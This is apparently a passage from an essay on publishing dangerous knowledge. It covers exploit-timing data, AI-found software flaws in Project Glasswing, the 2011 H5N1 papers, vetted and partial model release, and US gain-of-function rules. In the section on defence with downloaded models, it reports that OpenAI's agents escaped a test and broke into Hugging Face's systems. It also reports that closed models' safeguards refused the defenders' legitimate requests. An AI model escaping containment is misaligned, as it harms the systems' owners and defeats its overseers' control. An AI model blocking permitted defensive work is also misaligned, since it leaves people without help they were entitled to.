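| Median time from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws (Rapid7) | 8.5 days | 5 days |
| Mean time from publication to that list (Rapid7) | 61 days | 28.5 days |

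Both companies sell security services. The last two rows measure when officials listed a flaw, which may be long after the first attack, so faster work by officials would shorten the interval even if attackers were no faster. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with some evidence of attack. For about two thirds of them, the earliest date was only the date of a listing. They could find a dated repair for only 15.7%. In 59 cases they could show that the evidence of a repair came after the evidence of an attack, by a median of 7.6 days. For most exploited flaws, then, public records are too incomplete to establish whether defenders had a repair in time.

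AI may explain some of the acceleration. VulnCheck counted 16.5% more public exploits in 2025 than in 2024 and attributed much of the increase to AI, but much of the AI-written code did not work, so the count may overstate AI's effect.

A published repair can also reveal a flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examines 26,803 flaws whose repairs are public on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 97.1% of cases the repair appeared before the official notice of the flaw, by a median of 18 days. Anyone who could recognise it as a security repair had that time to work out the flaw, and open models such as GLM-5.3 can now do much of this analysis. The sample covers only flaws with a public repair, so these figures do not apply to products whose code is secret.

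The best recent evidence on whether more disclosure causes more attacks comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations early access to its closed model Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk compared the firms in this group with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before.

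Attackers did not exploit noticeably more of the firms' flaws. Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Over the 27 months before the launch they had disclosed about 342 flaws a month. If the total rose by two thirds, to about 570, the exploited share would fall from

6.5 ÷ 342 = 1.9% to 6.5 ÷ 570 = 1.1%

with no change in the number of attacks. Mosk accordingly interprets the falling share as dilution: the additional flaws were ones that attackers were not using. He cannot yet show that the firms removed flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. His counts are small enough to hide a moderate change in either direction, though they rule out a doubling of attacks.

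Public exploit code for the firms' flaws increased about as fast as disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, the result may not last once attackers have models that can turn a flaw into an attack with little effort. During most of his study, attackers had no model as capable as Mythos Preview.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

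In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the American government, asked the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let somebody repeat the work. It wanted officials to share those details with scientists and health authorities who needed them. The board could not block publication, but both journals delayed it.

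Supporters of full publication said that health laboratories could look for the same mutations in poultry samples and detect a dangerous strain early enough to destroy infected flocks and prepare vaccines. Scientists could also test existing vaccines and drugs against a virus that spread between mammals. Kawaoka reported that his version responded to a common flu drug, and argued that enough was already public for someone else to make such a virus.

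Critics replied that the countries with the most H5N1 examined few samples, often months late, so a list of mutations would seldom give a useful warning. Vaccine makers did not need a method for making the virus more contagious. A natural strain might also become more contagious through other mutations.

At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, a group of mostly flu researchers favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The majority thought that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that there was new evidence that knowing the mutations would help surveillance. Fouchier had also explained that ferrets infected through the air had not died.

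Officials had also found no lawful and workable way to carry out the board's original plan, which required giving the details to some foreign scientists and not to others. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he could send his paper to the journal. Both papers had appeared in full by June. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained that officials had set up the March meeting to favour publication.

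American health officials used the H5N1 research for surveillance. In 2012 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled an inventory of worrying mutations in the virus so that laboratories could compare new samples with it. This supports publishing the list of mutations, but only weakly supports publishing the methods, which surveillance laboratories do not need. Nobody seems to have measured how many outbreaks the list helped to catch, or whether the methods helped anyone with bad intentions.

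The case for publishing the H5N1 papers was weaker than for a software flaw under Shevlane and Dafoe's tests. Flu scientists already knew that H5N1 might become contagious, so the papers mostly confirmed an existing warning. Remedies existed, but producing enough vaccine for a pandemic takes months, and people have to agree to take it.

### Defence with downloaded models

Open weights helped Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI models, investigate an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Hugging Face's staff first asked closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked several of the requests. One manager said the safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking". The staff then ran GLM-5.2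 on the company's own computers, which also let them analyse the attack without sending the attackers' data or the stolen passwords outside the company.

Accounts differ on whether the model helped to stop the attack. According to Mint's headline, a Chinese model stopped it, and the manager said that the model had helped to contain it quickly. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) reports that the security team had already contained the intrusion before using GLM-5.2 to review it.

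Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted versions of their models to vetted security professionals, and Hugging Face might have arranged such access before the attack as an alternative to an open model. But it would still have had to send sensitive data to another company during an emergency, and a small firm might never pass the vetting.

The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Neither man offers measurements, but Papadatos is probably right about organisations that depend on other people's software. Mosk found that companies kept up with a large number of newly found flaws, but he could not observe whether customers installed the fixes, and many are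 slow to do so.

Open models probably help defenders most when they control the software they are protecting. A company can use one to search its own code for flaws before releasing it, or to study an intrusion in private. A hospital with old equipment and two technicians gets little from the same model, while a criminal can use it to work out which flaw a recent patch fixes and attack the hospital before the patch is installed.

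### Delay, partial release and vetted access

Authors can also choose something between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and software researchers commonly delay publication. A person who finds a flaw tells the company and waits, often for 90 days, before making the details public. The delay protects users if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, but users cannot take precautions against a flaw they do not know about, and attackers are already exploiting some of these flaws.

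Delay is harder for open-source software because the repair is publicly visible. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) proposes keeping security repairs out of the public code until the project is ready to send them to users, which would make such projects a little less open. The 18-day gap found in 2026 suggests that many projects still do not do this.

A government can also use a delay in publication for its own purposes. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a repair is available. The ministry therefore learns of flaws before the public can protect itself against them.

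Partial release means publishing part of the work and withholding the rest. When the University of Washington team introduced Grover in 2019, it published the code for building the model but gave the weights of the larger versions only to researchers who asked by email. It released those weights to everyone several months later. The arrangement took little effort and let other researchers work on detecting fake news. But the Brown students used the published code to replicate GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version as a precaution.

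Vetted access goes further, because the developer chooses who may use the full model. In Project Glasswing, the participants found and disclosed many more flaws, and Anthropic kept control of the model. But the project put independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, at a disadvantage. They had no access to Mythos Preview and had to compete with companies that did. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the participants' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch. Most kept looking for flaws, and they reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code, which may have made that software safer.

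A private company decided to exclude Chinese and Russian firms from the vetted group, although people around the world use their products. Restricting access also works only while the group has better tools than everyone else, and open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by only a few months.

### The American rules on hazardous biology

The American government has chosen to intervene in the most dangerous biological research before the experiment takes place. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, with serious consequences for society. The seven include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist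 who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky virus research, points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

If a project only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that the earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent. Purely computational work remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country or organisation that the government considers a concern. A federally funded laboratory may therefore build a model that designs viruses, but the policy applies as soon as the laboratory plans to make one of those viruses.

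The policy does little to restrict publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks them to flag such research, and the government suggests that journals consider reviewing risky papers more strictly. A project's safety plan may require researchers to inform a journal before they submit a paper. Universities should also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. As under NSDD-189, the main decision comes when an agency awards the money.

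This avoids the problem the advisory board had in 2012, when the experiments were finished and the only remaining question was who could read about them. But it also prevents some research from being done. According to the Chinese magazine *Keji Daobao* (2026), 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, much as supporters of the bird flu papers had argued.

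The text gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, though Infection Control Today reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping all such research in the United States would require further legislation. In November, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a report in *Science* on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA. Such rules could also affect people who have no federal grant and have read every published paper, because they would still need the DNA.
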